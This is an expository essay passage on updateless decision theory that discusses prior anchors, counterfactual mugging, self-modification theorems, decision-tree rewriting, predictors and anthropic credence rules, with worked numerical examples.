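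A third proposal anchors the prior to the agent's state of information when it commits to a policy. Suppose an agent that follows an ordinary updating theory X realises that it will sometimes act later in ways it now wishes it wouldn't. By the standards of X, it should commit at the first opportunity to the policy that its current beliefs favour. The resulting agent is known as Son of X. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* describes this as a general commitment to act in whatever way one would have committed to, had one known of the decision problem when making the commitment.

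Son of X has no reason to pay for the sake of possibilities it had already ruled out when it adopted its commitment. This is its situation if Omega asks for the $100 first, and the essay describes such an agent as "born into" the problem. The agent's choice also depends on the original theory X. Suppose an agent becomes updateless before the coin is tossed but after Omega has made its prediction. Son of causal decision theory refuses to pay, because its commitment can't have caused the earlier prediction. Son of evidential decision theory can still pay, because becoming updateless is evidence about what Omega predicted. An anchor therefore doesn't fully determine the agent's choice, and the agent also needs an account of how policies bear on events before the anchor.

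Wyeth has some sympathy for Son of evidential decision theory. An agent following it chooses its commitments using everything it knows at the time, and should do well in any problem of this sort that it saw coming. But he notes that an agent free to rewrite itself might make its commitments in the first moments of its existence, when it knows almost nothing. Its anchor would then be nearly as early as the one he objects to. He suggests that nobody should give a new agent the means to modify itself unless they can safely undo the changes and restart it.

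### What the designers know

The remaining candidate is what the agent's designers know. Wyeth argues for it from the position of someone who has to build an agent that works in the actual world. The designers know a good deal about that world. If they give the agent an anchor that lacks this knowledge, it will sometimes sacrifice things they care about to secure benefits in universes they know are not theirs. Wyeth thinks designers shouldn't build such an agent, and says of the early anchor, "I just would not build a robot that way."

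The argument can be made exact. Let D be the designers' probabilities, and let π_A be the best policy by anchor A. The designers value an agent with anchor A at

EU_D(π_A) = Σ D(h | π_A) × U(h)

No policy scores higher by D than π_D, so by the designers' standards no anchor is better than their own. An anchor with less information may lead the agent to make sacrifices for possibilities the designers have ruled out, and one with more may lead it to turn down bargains they would have welcomed. Designers who have seen Omega's coin land tails will want an agent that refuses to pay on that coin but pays on the next one. An imaginary opponent in Demski's essay likewise recommends using "exactly our own prior", neither broader nor better informed.

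This result assumes that the designers make a full update. Suppose the coin landed tails, but Omega would have paid the designers $10,000 on heads if it predicted that, after seeing tails, they would build an agent that hands over $100. The designers then face counterfactual mugging themselves, and their beliefs before the toss favor building the agent that pays. Wyeth's argument therefore applies only to designers who accept their own updates. It gives no reason to fully update to a designer who thinks that people should follow UDT from an earlier anchor.

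One reader of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* objected that a bad prior can harm any Bayesian agent. For example, an agent might go without apples all its life because it is convinced that a god who otherwise never intervenes will reward it for this after death. If a reasonable prior solves that problem, the reader asked, why wouldn't it also solve UDT's? The comparison holds for claims that experience can't test, like the one about the god, but it is less convincing for Lizard World. An updating agent drops Lizard World as soon as it sees that it is on Earth, whatever probability it started with, while an agent with an earlier anchor continues to act for the lizards' reward. A reasonable prior would have to give such worlds little influence from the start, which is a much stronger requirement than the agent staying open to them until the evidence comes in.

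Someone might also deny that the designers know which universes are unreal. Some people who think about UDT take seriously the idea that every mathematically possible universe exists, in which case the agent's sacrifices benefit real inhabitants of other universes. Wyeth can't rule this out but sees no direct reason to believe it. He suspects that these multiverses are only tools for reasoning about the one real universe. He also doubts that any workable agent could form preferences over all of them, and expects agents that care only about this universe to outcompete those that spread their efforts. These are reasons to give the multiverse a low weight in D, but they don't show that the weight is zero. Even a small weight can affect a decision if enough is at stake, as the 1/101 threshold illustrates, so the designers' anchor should include whatever doubt they have.

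In practice, designers can't write down their own probabilities. Demski considers designers who have narrowed their prior to two candidates and expect a superintelligent AI to be able to tell which is right. If an agent followed UDT with equal weight on both, it might make compromises that are catastrophic according to the correct one, so the designers would want it to update fully on which prior is theirs. Demski thinks people are in the same position with their own priors, because they are still working out which one to endorse. A later section covers how an agent might revise its prior when new ideas occur to it.

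### Whether a late anchor can justify anything

An obvious objection to letting the anchor move is that every observation is contained in some anchor, so an agent that may choose its anchor after seeing what happened can always choose one that justifies a full update. UDT then no longer rules out anything that an updating theory permits, and the agent could excuse any refusal to pay by saying that it was following UDT from its current beliefs.

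The objection succeeds against an agent that chooses its anchor case by case, but such an agent gains nothing by doing so. Suppose it plans to anchor before the toss when Omega pays out and after the toss when Omega asks for money. Omega pays out only if it predicts that the agent would pay on tails. This agent would refuse, so it never collects the $10,000. How an agent chooses its anchor is part of its policy, and by the agent's beliefs before the toss, choosing case by case is worth $0, while always anchoring before the toss is worth $4,950.

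That comparison uses the agent's earlier beliefs. By its beliefs after seeing tails, refusing is better by $100. The calculation that favoured the designers' own probabilities works for any set of probabilities, so an agent that uses its current beliefs to compare anchors will never rate another anchor above those beliefs. The opponent in Demski's dialogue similarly argues that an agent will always calculate that its own beliefs are the most valuable ones to have. Demski replies that this holds only for alternatives that the agent can describe in full. Alice can trust Bob's beliefs over hers without knowing what they are, if she thinks he has better information, and she can trust her own future beliefs in the same way. An agent with unlimited computing power could treat the contents of those beliefs as further observations and plan a response to each. A limited agent may need less computation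 to adopt the better-informed beliefs when they arrive, which is a reason for a later anchor.

The agent's current beliefs and options don't reveal its anchor either. Imagine two agents that have both seen the coin land tails and now have the same beliefs and options. One originally gave heads a probability of 1/2, while the other had good reason to think the coin was biased and gave it 1/200. If each keeps its original anchor, the first pays Omega and the second refuses. UDT therefore needs a source for information about the anchor, which ordinary causal and evidential theories can do without.

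The source of the anchor must be independent of the answer the agent would like in the case at hand, or the charge of triviality stands. An actual commitment meets this test. Whether the agent made one before it learned how the coin fell is a matter of fact, and the date of the commitment fixes the anchor for every later problem, including those in which the agent would prefer a different one. The information the designers had when they built the agent also meets the test. In both cases, the agent is justified in updating fully on what was known at that point and in refusing to update fully on what comes later.

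The agent's preferences are another possible source. According to *Disentangling four motivations*, someone might pay Omega because they care about what happens in the world where the coin fell heads, perhaps because they believe that world exists. The probabilities in the anchor then partly express how much the agent cares about each world. This reason works even for an agent born into the problem, provided it gives enough credence to a world in which the coin fell the other way. It doesn't work for an orthodox causal theorist, whose payment can't cause anything in the other world. It also fails when Omega replaces the coin with the trillionth digit of π, since, according to the essay, it makes no sense to care about a world in which that digit is different. On this account, an agent that cares only about the branch it occupies has good reason to update fully every time. The anchor is no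 longer arbitrary, but anyone who disputes the agent's choice has to dispute its values.

Demski would like a standard that varies less from agent to agent. He observes that people who pose counterfactual mugging usually describe a coin that has already landed, then silently construct a prior in which it is still 50–50. He thinks this step is important and needs justification, since a coin that has landed tails is not "really" 50–50 in any obvious sense. Demski suggests calling the coin fair if it fits naturally into a sequence of tosses that come up heads about half the time, with no pattern the agent could exploit. That would give a reason for using 1/2 that doesn't depend on when the agent learned the result. It still leaves open how the agent should treat observations that belong to no such sequence, and why it should judge policies by that frequency once it knows how this toss came out.

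### Regret and the wish to bind oneself

A defender of early anchors may argue that an agent with a later one lets its earlier self down. Before the toss, that self would have paid up to $4,950 to ensure that the agent would pay on tails, so a full update seems to throw away something the agent itself valued.

An agent switched on after the toss, with the result already in its memory, had no earlier self and never held the beliefs by which paying was worth $4,950. If an earlier self did exist and made a commitment, the agent's anchor is already earlier than the toss. If it made no commitment, the defender of the early anchor can say only that it would have made one if it had thought of Omega. That can't settle the matter, because earlier selves disagree. The agent's pre-toss self would have bound it to pay, but a still earlier self, unsure whether it was on Earth or in Lizard World, might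 have bound it to refuse. To decide which of these wishes counts, the defender needs an independent reason for preferring one state of information to another, which the regret objection was supposed to provide.

Regret is a more serious problem for an agent that re-anchors at every step, because it can foresee that it will refuse to pay. Before each new toss, it would pay almost $4,950 for a device that forces it to hand over the $100, so someone could repeatedly profit by selling it these devices. An agent that fixed its anchor before the toss doesn't need the device, since it will pay anyway. The agent that anchored between two tosses doesn't need one either. It refuses to pay on the first coin, but nothing it could do now would improve its position by its own standards, and it will carry out its plan for the second.

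Demski's 2024 dialogue raised the objection that any agent that updates has an incentive to turn itself into one that doesn't. Demski replied that, as far as he knew, nobody had proved that UDT itself was free of such incentives. *Understanding Trust* supplies some first proofs, which it calls mathematical sketches. It defines a property of an agent as one that "tiles" if an agent that has it is not motivated to change it, and examines whether an agent following UDT would ever strictly prefer to modify itself.

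In their model, some actions are self-modifying, which means they force the agent to give certain responses to certain other observations. Each such action has a twin that looks the same from outside but doesn't modify the agent. For example, a robot might solder its own circuits or only pretend to. A policy's effective policy is the outward behaviour it produces once all its self-modifications have taken effect. The agent can behave the same way without self-modifying if its policy replaces each self-modifying action with its twin and includes the forced responses directly.

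The first theorem concerns the version of UDT that ranks whole policies. Its one substantive assumption is Policy Fairness, which says that two policies with the same effective behaviour have the same expected utility. Any policy that includes self-modification has an effective policy that produces the same behaviour without it, so by Policy Fairness the two are equally good. Therefore no self-modifying policy is strictly better than every policy without self-modification. For example, before Omega's toss, a robot that solders itself into paying expects $4,950, and so does one that pretends to solder and then pays. Some fairness assumption of this kind is necessary, because an environment that penalized agents for not modifying themselves would give them a reason to do it.

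Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation fixes every response, so the agent never has to trust a later decision. They want results that respect what Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called the Vingean Principle, that an agent should be able to trust its later self without predicting exactly what it will do. They therefore turn to Dai's first version of UDT, which ranks responses individually. That version can fall into coordination traps, as in the offer of $10 or $20, and an agent caught in one would have a reason to rewrite itself.

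A second theorem excludes these traps by assumption. Policy Coordination requires that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's responses also looks at least as good to the agent when considered alone. If Policy Fairness also holds, the agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. The authors object that their theorem's conclusion comes almost entirely from assuming that the agent's decisions are good.

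Their third theorem is more ambitious and has five assumptions:

- Each self-modifying action changes exactly one response, to a different observation, and can't force further self-modification.
- Taking a self-modifying action is worth the same as performing its harmless twin while already having the response that it would force.
- For any two observations, the agent expects a response described only as "the best one" to do at least as well as the best specific pair of responses it can find.
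- The agent is certain that the response that looks best for one observation alone is also best when it chooses responses to both together.
- The agent is certain that its actions follow the UDT rule, though it needn't know which actions these will be.

Under these assumptions the agent again has no strict preference for modifying itself, and it concludes this by reasoning about its decision rule, without a list of its future choices. The paper's appendix gives a variation with somewhat different assumptions about the best response and coordination. The paper calls the limits on self-modification severe, and it leaves unsolved the difficulties that arise because the agent has to form expectations about its own expectations. It also compares the third assumption, which is demanding for an agent with limited computing power, to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what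 it is.

In all these theorems, the agent judges policies by the same probabilities p throughout. The assumptions limit what p can imply about the agent's own responses and their value, but none of them requires p to date from before any particular observation. The first theorem therefore applies to an agent anchored after Omega's coin has landed tails as well as to one anchored before the toss, but not to one that replaces p after every observation. The results support an agent that fully updates on what it already knows and then keeps its anchor fixed, and they give no reason to move that anchor to an earlier point.

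## Moving the root of the decision tree

Putting an observation inside the anchor changes the probabilities an agent uses to judge its policies. The agent can reach the same choice by instead redrawing its decision tree to start at the decision it now faces. For example, someone has redrawn the tree this way if they tell Omega that the coin has landed and the only open question is whether to pay $100.

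Given an observation o, moving the root takes four steps:

1. Mark every path through the tree on which the agent sees o.
2. Delete the other paths.
3. Divide the probability of each remaining path by P(o), so that the probabilities again sum to one.
4. Make the present choice the root. If the agent could be at any of several points when it sees o, put a chance move in front of them with the rescaled probabilities, and join them into an information set, which is a group of points that the agent can't tell apart and at which it must therefore choose alike.

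In *Identifying Subtree Perfectness in Decision Trees*, Huntley and Troffaes (2012) solve a small tree both ways. A chance move leads to A₁ or A₂ with equal probability. After A₁, the agent can take a sure payoff of 1 or a gamble that pays 2 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing. After A₂, it has no choice and receives 3 with probability 0.4. In the full tree, taking the gamble is worth 0.5 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.2, and taking the sure payoff is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.1.

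Suppose the agent observes A₁. The gamble's two outcomes had probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 in the full tree, which rescale to 0.6 and 0.4 in the new tree. There the gamble is worth 1.2 and the sure payoff is worth 1. The gamble is better in both trees, but the gap has doubled because the agent dropped a contribution of 0.6 that both options shared and divided the rest by 1/2. If A₁ has probability zero, both plans are worth 1.2 in the full tree, while the gamble is still better in the new one. Huntley and Troffaes find that, for an agent that maximises expected utility, the two trees can disagree only in this way, though their result rests on an assumption that predictors violate.

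### When the new tree keeps the old ranking

The new tree ranks the agent's options as the old one did if P(o) is positive and three conditions hold:

- No information set has points on both sides of the cut.
- The deleted part of the tree has the same expected payoff whatever the agent chooses now.
- The probability of reaching the present choice doesn't depend on what the agent would choose there.

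An "option" here includes whatever the agent plans to do later in the new tree. The requirements on the deleted payoff and on P(o) are the same as in the algebra of conditioning. Counterfactual mugging violates the first, and Parfit's hitchhiker violates the second.

The requirement on information sets matters for agents that forget. Suppose an agent sees a fair coin land tails in the evening but forgets the result by morning, when it must choose one of two doors. After tails, the left door is worth 10 and the right door 4. After heads, the left door is worth nothing and the right door 10. If the agent sees tails, it can also spend 1 that evening on a key that adds 3 to the left door's value.

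| Evening, after tails | Morning | Value if tails | Value if heads | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the key | Left door | 12 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Don't buy | Left door | 10 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Buy the key | Right door | 3 | 10 | 6.5 |
| Don't buy | Right door | 4 | 10 | 7.0 |

With the root moved to tails, the best plan is to buy the key and take the left door, which yields 12. The best plan for the whole tree is to save the money and take the right door. The key affects neither how the coin falls nor what happens after heads. But the agent makes the same morning choice in both branches, and moving the root makes it plan as though it could take the left door only after tails. Resolving in the evening to go left doesn't help, because the agent will forget the resolution along with the coin.

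*Towards a New Decision Theory* already contains a version of these conditions. Dai represents the possible worlds as programs. The agent's algorithm ignores programs that never call it with the present input and are logically independent of its output. It needn't set their probabilities to zero or rescale the others. Dai's agent thus drops a branch only when nothing there depends on its choice. In counterfactual mugging, it has to keep the heads branch in the calculation even though it knows that the coin fell tails, whereas an updating agent would drop that branch because it is false.

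Arbital's encyclopaedia entry *Updateless decision theories* similarly distinguishes between classes of problem. A problem is a fair test of a theory that updates only if its payoffs depend on what the agent does with the inputs it actually received. For an updateless theory, fair problems also include those whose payoffs depend on what the agent would do with any possible input. A tree with its root at the present choice can represent only the narrower class, because it leaves out responses to observations that didn't occur.

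### Subgames and subtrees

Game theorists also cut trees into subgames. Huntley and Troffaes describe a subgame as "a part of a game that is again a game". By the usual definition, a subgame starts at a single point, contains everything that can follow from that point, and doesn't split any information set. This definition rules out the cut between heads and tails in the case of the two doors.

The definition has no clause about deleted payoffs or about the probability of reaching the subgame, because an ordinary game tree doesn't need one. Its chance moves have fixed probabilities, each payoff depends only on the path that leads to it, and a choice can affect only what comes after it. If one adds a predictor whose move depends on the agent's policy, a part of the tree can satisfy the whole definition and still be unsafe to cut out. (In another respect moving the root is more permissive than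 taking a subgame, because it allows several starting points behind a chance move.)

In games with several players and hidden information, much can depend on the information sets. In poker, the success of a bet on a strong hand depends partly on how often the player would have made the same bet on a weak one, because the opponent sees the bet and not the cards. A player who looks at a strong hand and deletes the weak ones from the tree is left with a tree in which the opponent knows what the player holds. For this reason, *The Update Equivalence Framework for Decision Time Planning*, a paper on algorithms for such games, calls it unsound to treat subtrees in isolation. The methods with guarantees start from a public belief state, a probability distribution over the possible histories given the public information and the policies the players have followed so far. In effect, these methods move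 the root using only public information, so a player still plans for the different hands they could be holding.

Huntley and Troffaes study subtree perfectness, a property of a single agent's choices that they adapted from the game theorist Reinhard Selten's work on subgames. An agent has it if the best plan for a large tree, restricted to any subtree that the plan can reach, is also the best plan for that subtree by itself. For example, suppose a diner can take scones now or go on to choose between cake and ice cream. If she has the property and plans to skip the scones and have ice cream, she will also choose ice cream when offered only cake and ice cream. The property lets an agent solve a tree by working backwards from the end. Huntley and Troffaes observe that it excludes counterfactual reasoning, which they say may make it desirable from some philosophical points of view. They find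 that almost no choice rule except maximising expected utility has the property in general.

Their analysis assumes act-state independence, meaning that the agent's decision does not affect how it assesses the possible states of the world. Omega breaks that assumption. In counterfactual mugging, an agent can maximise expected utility over policies and still lack subtree perfectness at tails, which has probability 1/2.

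### How AlephNeil draws a predictor

AlephNeil (2010), in *What is Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory?*, explains UDT almost entirely with trees. The agent chooses at Player nodes, and chance chooses at Nature nodes, with probabilities fixed at the outset. Coloured boxes group the Player nodes at which the agent sees the same data, and the agent must use one strategy throughout a box. Greying out branches represents updating. When the agent sees blue, it greys out every branch that doesn't pass through a blue Player node, then picks the best action from the branches that remain.

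In a tree with only Player and Nature nodes, a player that never forgets can safely move the root. From inside any box, it can work out the relative probabilities of the points it might be at, so it can solve the tree backwards as long as the game is sure to end. AlephNeil adds that if utility is a sum of amounts earned at each move, the player can treat each box as a separate problem. *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* likewise describes ordinary expected utility maximisation as UDT restricted to single-player games with perfect recall.

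AlephNeil represents a predictor with an Omega node. The branch that follows the node depends on the agent's strategy for a particular box, even if the agent never carries it out. AlephNeil compares such predictors to telepathic robots, which have no aims of their own and respond mechanically to what they read in the player's mind. For any given strategy, every Omega node has a definite outcome or a definite probability for each outcome, so the strategy's expected utility is no harder to calculate than before. UDT does this calculation with no part of the tree greyed out.

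In counterfactual mugging, the Player node is on the tails branch and the Omega node is on the heads branch. An agent that sees tails greys out the heads branch, including the Omega node, which is the only place outside the tails branch where the agent's strategy makes a difference.

AlephNeil also proposes replacing the Omega node with a second Player node in the same box. The puzzle then becomes a game in which somebody tosses a fair coin out of the agent's sight, and pushing a button loses $100 on tails and gains $10,000 on heads. In this version, an information set that spans both branches represents the agent's influence on heads, so even the ordinary definition of a subgame forbids starting the tree at tails. In *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT*, cousin_it (2014) treats UDT problems in general as one-player games with information sets, and says that counterfactual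 mugging fits this form only if the tree has a decision node for Omega's simulation of the player. cousin_it reports that some people accept such a node, while others feel that it raises confusing questions about what an observation is.

### Trees that leave out the predictor's dependence

The conditions for moving the root apply to the tree as drawn, so a tree that omits an influence can still meet them. Suppose someone draws Omega's prediction as a Nature node, so that after heads Omega predicts payment with probability 0.7 whatever the agent's policy. In the full tree, paying is worth 0.5 × 0.7 × 10,000 − 50 = 3,450 and refusing is worth 3,500. With the root moved to tails, paying is worth −100 and refusing is worth 0.

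Refusing ranks first in both trees. No information set crosses the cut, and the value of the heads branch and the probability of tails are the same under either policy, so the rewriting appears valid. But refusing already ranked first before the agent deleted anything, because of the assumption that payers and refusers have the same chance of a favourable prediction. With a perfect Omega, that chance is 1 for a payer and 0 for a refuser, which reverses the ranking in the full tree.

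A causal decision theorist would defend the Nature node by saying that Omega has already made its prediction. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* explains the dispute by what an agent holds constant when it supposes that it acts differently. On a causal theory, anything causally upstream of the act keeps the probability it has given the agent's current information. Functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT, supposes a different output of the agent's decision function and lets a predictor's forecast vary with that output. A causal theorist may therefore cut the tree at tails without changing the ranking, but anyone who thinks the prediction should vary with the policy has no reason to accept the tree.

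Moving the root can also lose a predictor even when it deletes no paths. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. The agent can take the closed box alone, or take it together with $1,000 in plain view. Every path passes through the agent's choice, so nothing needs to be deleted or rescaled. But the Omega node comes before the choice. If the agent puts its choice at the root and treats the contents of the closed box as a chance move with fixed probabilities, taking both yields $1,000 more whatever those probabilities are. AlephNeil notes that taking one box is best if the agent conditions on nothing, and that taking both is best if it conditions on the prediction. To avoid assuming the causal answer, the agent must keep any Omega node that survives the cut as an Omega node in the new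 tree.

A decision tree can also show an influence that isn't there. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, but smoking doesn't cause cancer. With an Omega node for the lesion, the tree would look like Newcomb's problem with an imperfect predictor, and UDT would advise against smoking. AlephNeil uses a Nature node instead, so UDT advises smoking. This is justified because UDT treats the agent as controlling its own source code. If a lesion made people choose to smoke, part of that code would already be written, but UDT discards any existing code before deciding what to write.

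One reader of AlephNeil's post thought that reframing the problem to get the correct answer seemed like cheating. Another complained that readers couldn't tell the lesion from Newcomb's predictor in the drawings without a paragraph of commentary. In the discussion of cousin_it's model, lackofcheese remarked that anyone can agree on the best strategy for a given diagram, but still needs a theory of why the diagram should look like that. An agent needs such a theory before it can justify a full update by moving the root.

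### The combined argument

Moving the root and anchoring late can be put together as one argument for a full update. No published source seems to state it in full, so what follows is a reconstruction from the parts:

1. An agent should judge policies by the probabilities in its anchor.
2. The agent's anchor contains the observation o.
3. Only branches compatible with the anchor belong in the tree.
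4. Nothing of value outside those branches depends on the present choice.
5. Therefore, the agent should update fully on o.

If the first two premises are true, paths without o carry no weight, so deleting them can't change the value of any policy. The rule about which branches belong in the tree then affects only how the tree is written down, and the claim that nothing of value depends on the choice elsewhere is unnecessary. Even if Omega pays $10,000 on heads to every agent that would pay on tails, that payment adds $10,000 multiplied by zero to expected utility.

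An agent anchored before the toss can't use the second premise, because the heads branch is compatible with its anchor and therefore belongs in the tree. To ignore that branch, the agent has to show that its choice makes no difference there, and premise 4 is too weak for this. The hitchhiker's case arguably satisfies premise 4, since the desert is worth 0 whatever the traveller would do in town, but the choice still matters because a traveller who would refuse to pay doesn't get the lift. The premise needs to cover the probability of reaching the choice as well, and to exclude information sets that cross the cut.

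The combined argument is therefore two arguments with the same conclusion. One needs a late anchor but does not need independence, while the other works from an early anchor but needs independence. It is easy to switch between them by accident at premise 3, by reading "compatible with the anchor" as "compatible with the evidence". If an agent claims to judge policies from before the toss but deletes the heads branch because it sees tails, it has changed its anchor, even though it appears only to have simplified its tree.

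With a late anchor, moving the root saves work, sometimes a lot of it, but adds no justification. According to Wakker, a drawback of sticking to one's original plans is that a present decision then depends on everything that might have happened but didn't. The economist Mark Machina accepted this in principle, but suggested in 1989 that one may ignore unrealised events from long ago if their effect on the distant future has faded. His reason for deleting these events is that they no longer have any influence, so even an agent with an early anchor can use it.

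Someone therefore has to choose the root of any tree small enough to draw. As Demski notes in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, people generally take the prior from the probabilities stated in the problem, so starting the tree at Omega's coin toss also means using a prior from before the toss.

A comment on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* comes close to the late-anchor argument. The commenter holds that the ultimate justification for not updating is the future benefit one expects from that policy, so someone who expects none might as well update. After tails, refusing to update offers no future benefit on this coin, so this principle favours keeping the $100. But the principle measures benefit by the agent's current beliefs. Someone who anchors before the toss would count the $10,000 on heads and would therefore reject the principle. The comment thus gives a motive for a late anchor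 but no independent argument against an early one.

In *Coherent Care*, Demski distinguishes a decision-point, which consists of a state of belief and a set of available actions, from a decision problem, which takes a whole decision procedure and returns an outcome. A decision problem can call the procedure at several decision-points, and a predictor's hypothetical question is one such call. Moving the root to the present choice reduces the problem to one of its decision-points and discards the other calls. Demski therefore argues against reconciling the two trees by saying that they answer different questions, with the tree rooted at the present choice giving the best action there and the larger tree giving the best policy overall.

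Demski holds that one should judge a procedure by how well it does on average over the whole problem, and that the parts of a single agent shouldn't work against one another. By that standard, the discarded consultations matter, and the larger tree is the right one. But he acknowledges that a decision problem of this kind doesn't specify which prior the procedure should use. His argument is therefore a reason to keep branches that have weight in the agent's prior, but it doesn't determine which branches have weight.

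### A doubtful coin and a mediocre predictor

Sometimes the anchor contains strong evidence for the observation but not the observation itself, and the predictor is only slightly better than chance. The other branch then has a little weight and the agent has a little influence there, so neither version of the argument strictly applies, but a full update may still be right.

Let q be the anchor's credence in heads, and let Omega predict either disposition correctly with probability a. With Nesov's amounts, the earlier condition for paying to be the better policy becomes

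q(2a − 1) × 10,000 > (1 − q) × 100

Suppose the anchor includes a report of tails from a source that is right 95 per cent of the time, so q is 0.05. The agent has since seen that the coin fell tails. The right side of the inequality is 95. The left side is 100 if Omega is right 60 per cent of the time, and 50 if Omega is right 55 per cent of the time. Refusing also has some expected value, because a fallible Omega sometimes pays a refuser by mistake.

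| Omega's accuracy | Value of paying, by the anchor | Value of refusing, by the anchor | Better policy | Choice with the root moved to tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | $205 | $200 | Pay | Refuse |
| 0.55 | $180 | $225 | Refuse | Refuse |

At 55 per cent, the agent can move the root without harm, even though the heads branch isn't independent of its choice. At 60 per cent, moving the root leads to the wrong choice by the anchor's standard, but the expected loss is only $5, compared with $405 for a perfect Omega and the same report.

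Rearranging the inequality gives the accuracy that Omega needs before paying becomes the better policy:

a > 1/2 + (1 − q)/(200q)

| Credence in heads at the anchor | Accuracy above which paying is better |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.505 |
| 0.10 | 0.545 |
| 0.05 | 0.595 |
| 0.02 | 0.745 |
| 1/101 (about 0.0099) | 1 |

An agent whose credence in heads is below 1/101 can safely move the root however good a predictor Omega is, even though its anchor still leaves some chance of heads.

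Two different defences of refusing can lead to the same action because each makes the product q(2a − 1), and with it the whole left side, zero. A late anchor makes q zero. A tree with a Nature node in place of Omega makes 2a − 1 zero, because the prediction no longer varies with the policy. An agent's refusal therefore doesn't reveal whether it has ruled out heads or denies having any influence there. To tell which, one would have to change the problem to use a coin that nobody has tossed yet. An agent that refuses the original problem because of a late anchor will pay in this one if Omega is accurate enough. An agent that denies any influence on a prediction already made will still refuse if Omega has already examined the agent.

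An agent that is unsure how accurate Omega is can use its average estimate of a, provided that this uncertainty is independent of the coin. Suppose it thinks Omega is equally likely to be a fraud who guesses at random or a predictor who is right 70 per cent of the time. The average is then 0.60. With the same 95 per cent report of tails in its anchor, the agent should pay, and the margin is again $5.

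## Giving the predictor's simulation a place in the tree

An agent can also rewrite its tree by adding a choice instead of deleting branches. AlephNeil's second drawing of counterfactual mugging does this by replacing Omega's prediction on the heads branch with a Player node. If Omega predicts by running a detailed simulation of the agent, the new node represents the simulation's choice. Omega wants to know how the agent would respond to tails, so it tells the simulation that the coin landed tails, even though it landed heads. An agent that hears "tails" can't be sure how the coin landed, because it may be the simulation.

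Assume that Omega runs one simulation, and only on heads. Something then hears "tails" exactly once whichever way the coin falls, so the agent gives a probability of 1/2 to being real and 1/2 to being simulated. If it is real, paying costs $100. If it is simulated, paying causes Omega to give the real agent $10,000. The value of paying is

1/2 × (−100) + 1/2 × 10,000 = 4,950

and the value of refusing is 0. UDT gets the same figure from the prior, but this agent has conditioned on everything it observed and has counted only what its action would cause. The figures match because every path through the new tree contains the observation. P(o) is 1, nothing of value lies outside o, and conditioning removes no branches.

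The simulation argument justifies an agent that fully updates and pays, whereas late anchors and moved roots justify one that fully updates and refuses. The paying agent's evidence is that it has heard a report of tails, which is weaker than the fact that the coin landed tails.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, credit Scott Aaronson and Radford Neal, among others, with applying this idea to Newcomb's problem in 2005 and 2006. A causal reasoner who gives equal credence to being real and being simulated finds that taking only the closed box is better by 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* extends the argument to counterfactual mugging. When readers there objected that it implicitly assumed backward causation, one defender replied that the real and simulated agents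 are two people making two decisions, and neither knows which one they are. Someone might likewise know that they descend from a famous person without knowing whether they are a grandchild or a great-grandchild, and causal decision theory can handle that uncertainty.

### Transparent Newcomb

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see into both boxes. The small box holds $1,000. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box only if it predicts that the agent would take just that box on seeing it full. If the agent sees a full large box and believes what it sees, it takes both boxes, because that yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. But a perfect predictor never fills the large box for an agent that would take both. Seeing the full box is therefore a policy-dependent observation, like the hitchhiker's arrival in town.

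In this version, the predictor first shows a full box to a simulation, and fills the real box only if the simulation takes the large box alone. The simulation sees a full box under every policy, so P(o) is again 1. Suppose the agent expects to take only the large box when it is full, and to collect the $1,000 when it is empty. The agent has equal credence in being real and being simulated.

| Choice on seeing a full box | Real agent's payoff if this is the simulation | Payoff if this is the real choice | Expected value |
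|---|---|---|---|
| Take the large box only | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Take both | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $501,000 |

An agent that expects to take both boxes can't settle on that plan. On that plan, the real agent never sees a full box, so an agent that sees one must be the simulation. Taking one box would then raise the real agent's payoff from $1,000 to $1,001,000. *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem* points out that the possibility of being inside the simulation would make both causal and evidential agents behave updatelessly here.

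### Self-indication and self-sampling

Equal credences were an obvious choice because, whichever way the coin landed, only the simulation or only the real agent heard "tails". Suppose instead that Omega runs its simulation before the toss, in case it needs the prediction. Then only the simulation hears "tails" if the coin lands heads, but both the simulation and the real agent hear it if the coin lands tails. The agent now needs a rule for dividing its credence among three places it might be.

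Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), the agent's credence in being at a place is proportional to the expected number of times that something with its evidence is there, so each of the three places gets 1/3. The relevant version of the self-sampling assumption (SSA) takes the probability of each complete history, given that the evidence occurs at least once, and divides it equally among the places in that history where the evidence occurs. The simulation on heads then gets 1/2, and the two places on tails get 1/4 each.

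Philosophers usually compare the rules using the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters toss a fair coin and wake Beauty once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory between awakenings. On waking, she gives heads a probability of 1/3 under self-indication and 1/2 under self-sampling, so people also call the rules thirding and halving.

Conitzer's *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* approaches the dispute by checking what each belief recommends in a decision problem and whether the result looks reasonable from outside. Omega's early simulation provides such a test. Judged by the prior, paying is the better policy if the prize is more than $100. The table gives the prize above which each kind of agent pays.

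| Rule for credences | Causal reasoner | Evidential reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-indication | $100 | $200 |
| Self-sampling | $50 | $100 |

A causal reasoner considers changing the choice at one place while leaving the others alone. With self-sampling, it gives the real request too little weight. For a prize of $60, it values paying at 1/2 × 60 − 1/4 × 100 = $5, although the policy loses $20 on average. An evidential reasoner assumes that everything with its evidence makes the same choice, so it already links the choices at the two places on tails. Adding self-indication then counts the tails branch twice. To match the prior, causal reasoning therefore needs self-indication and evidential reasoning needs self-sampling.

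### The absent-minded driver

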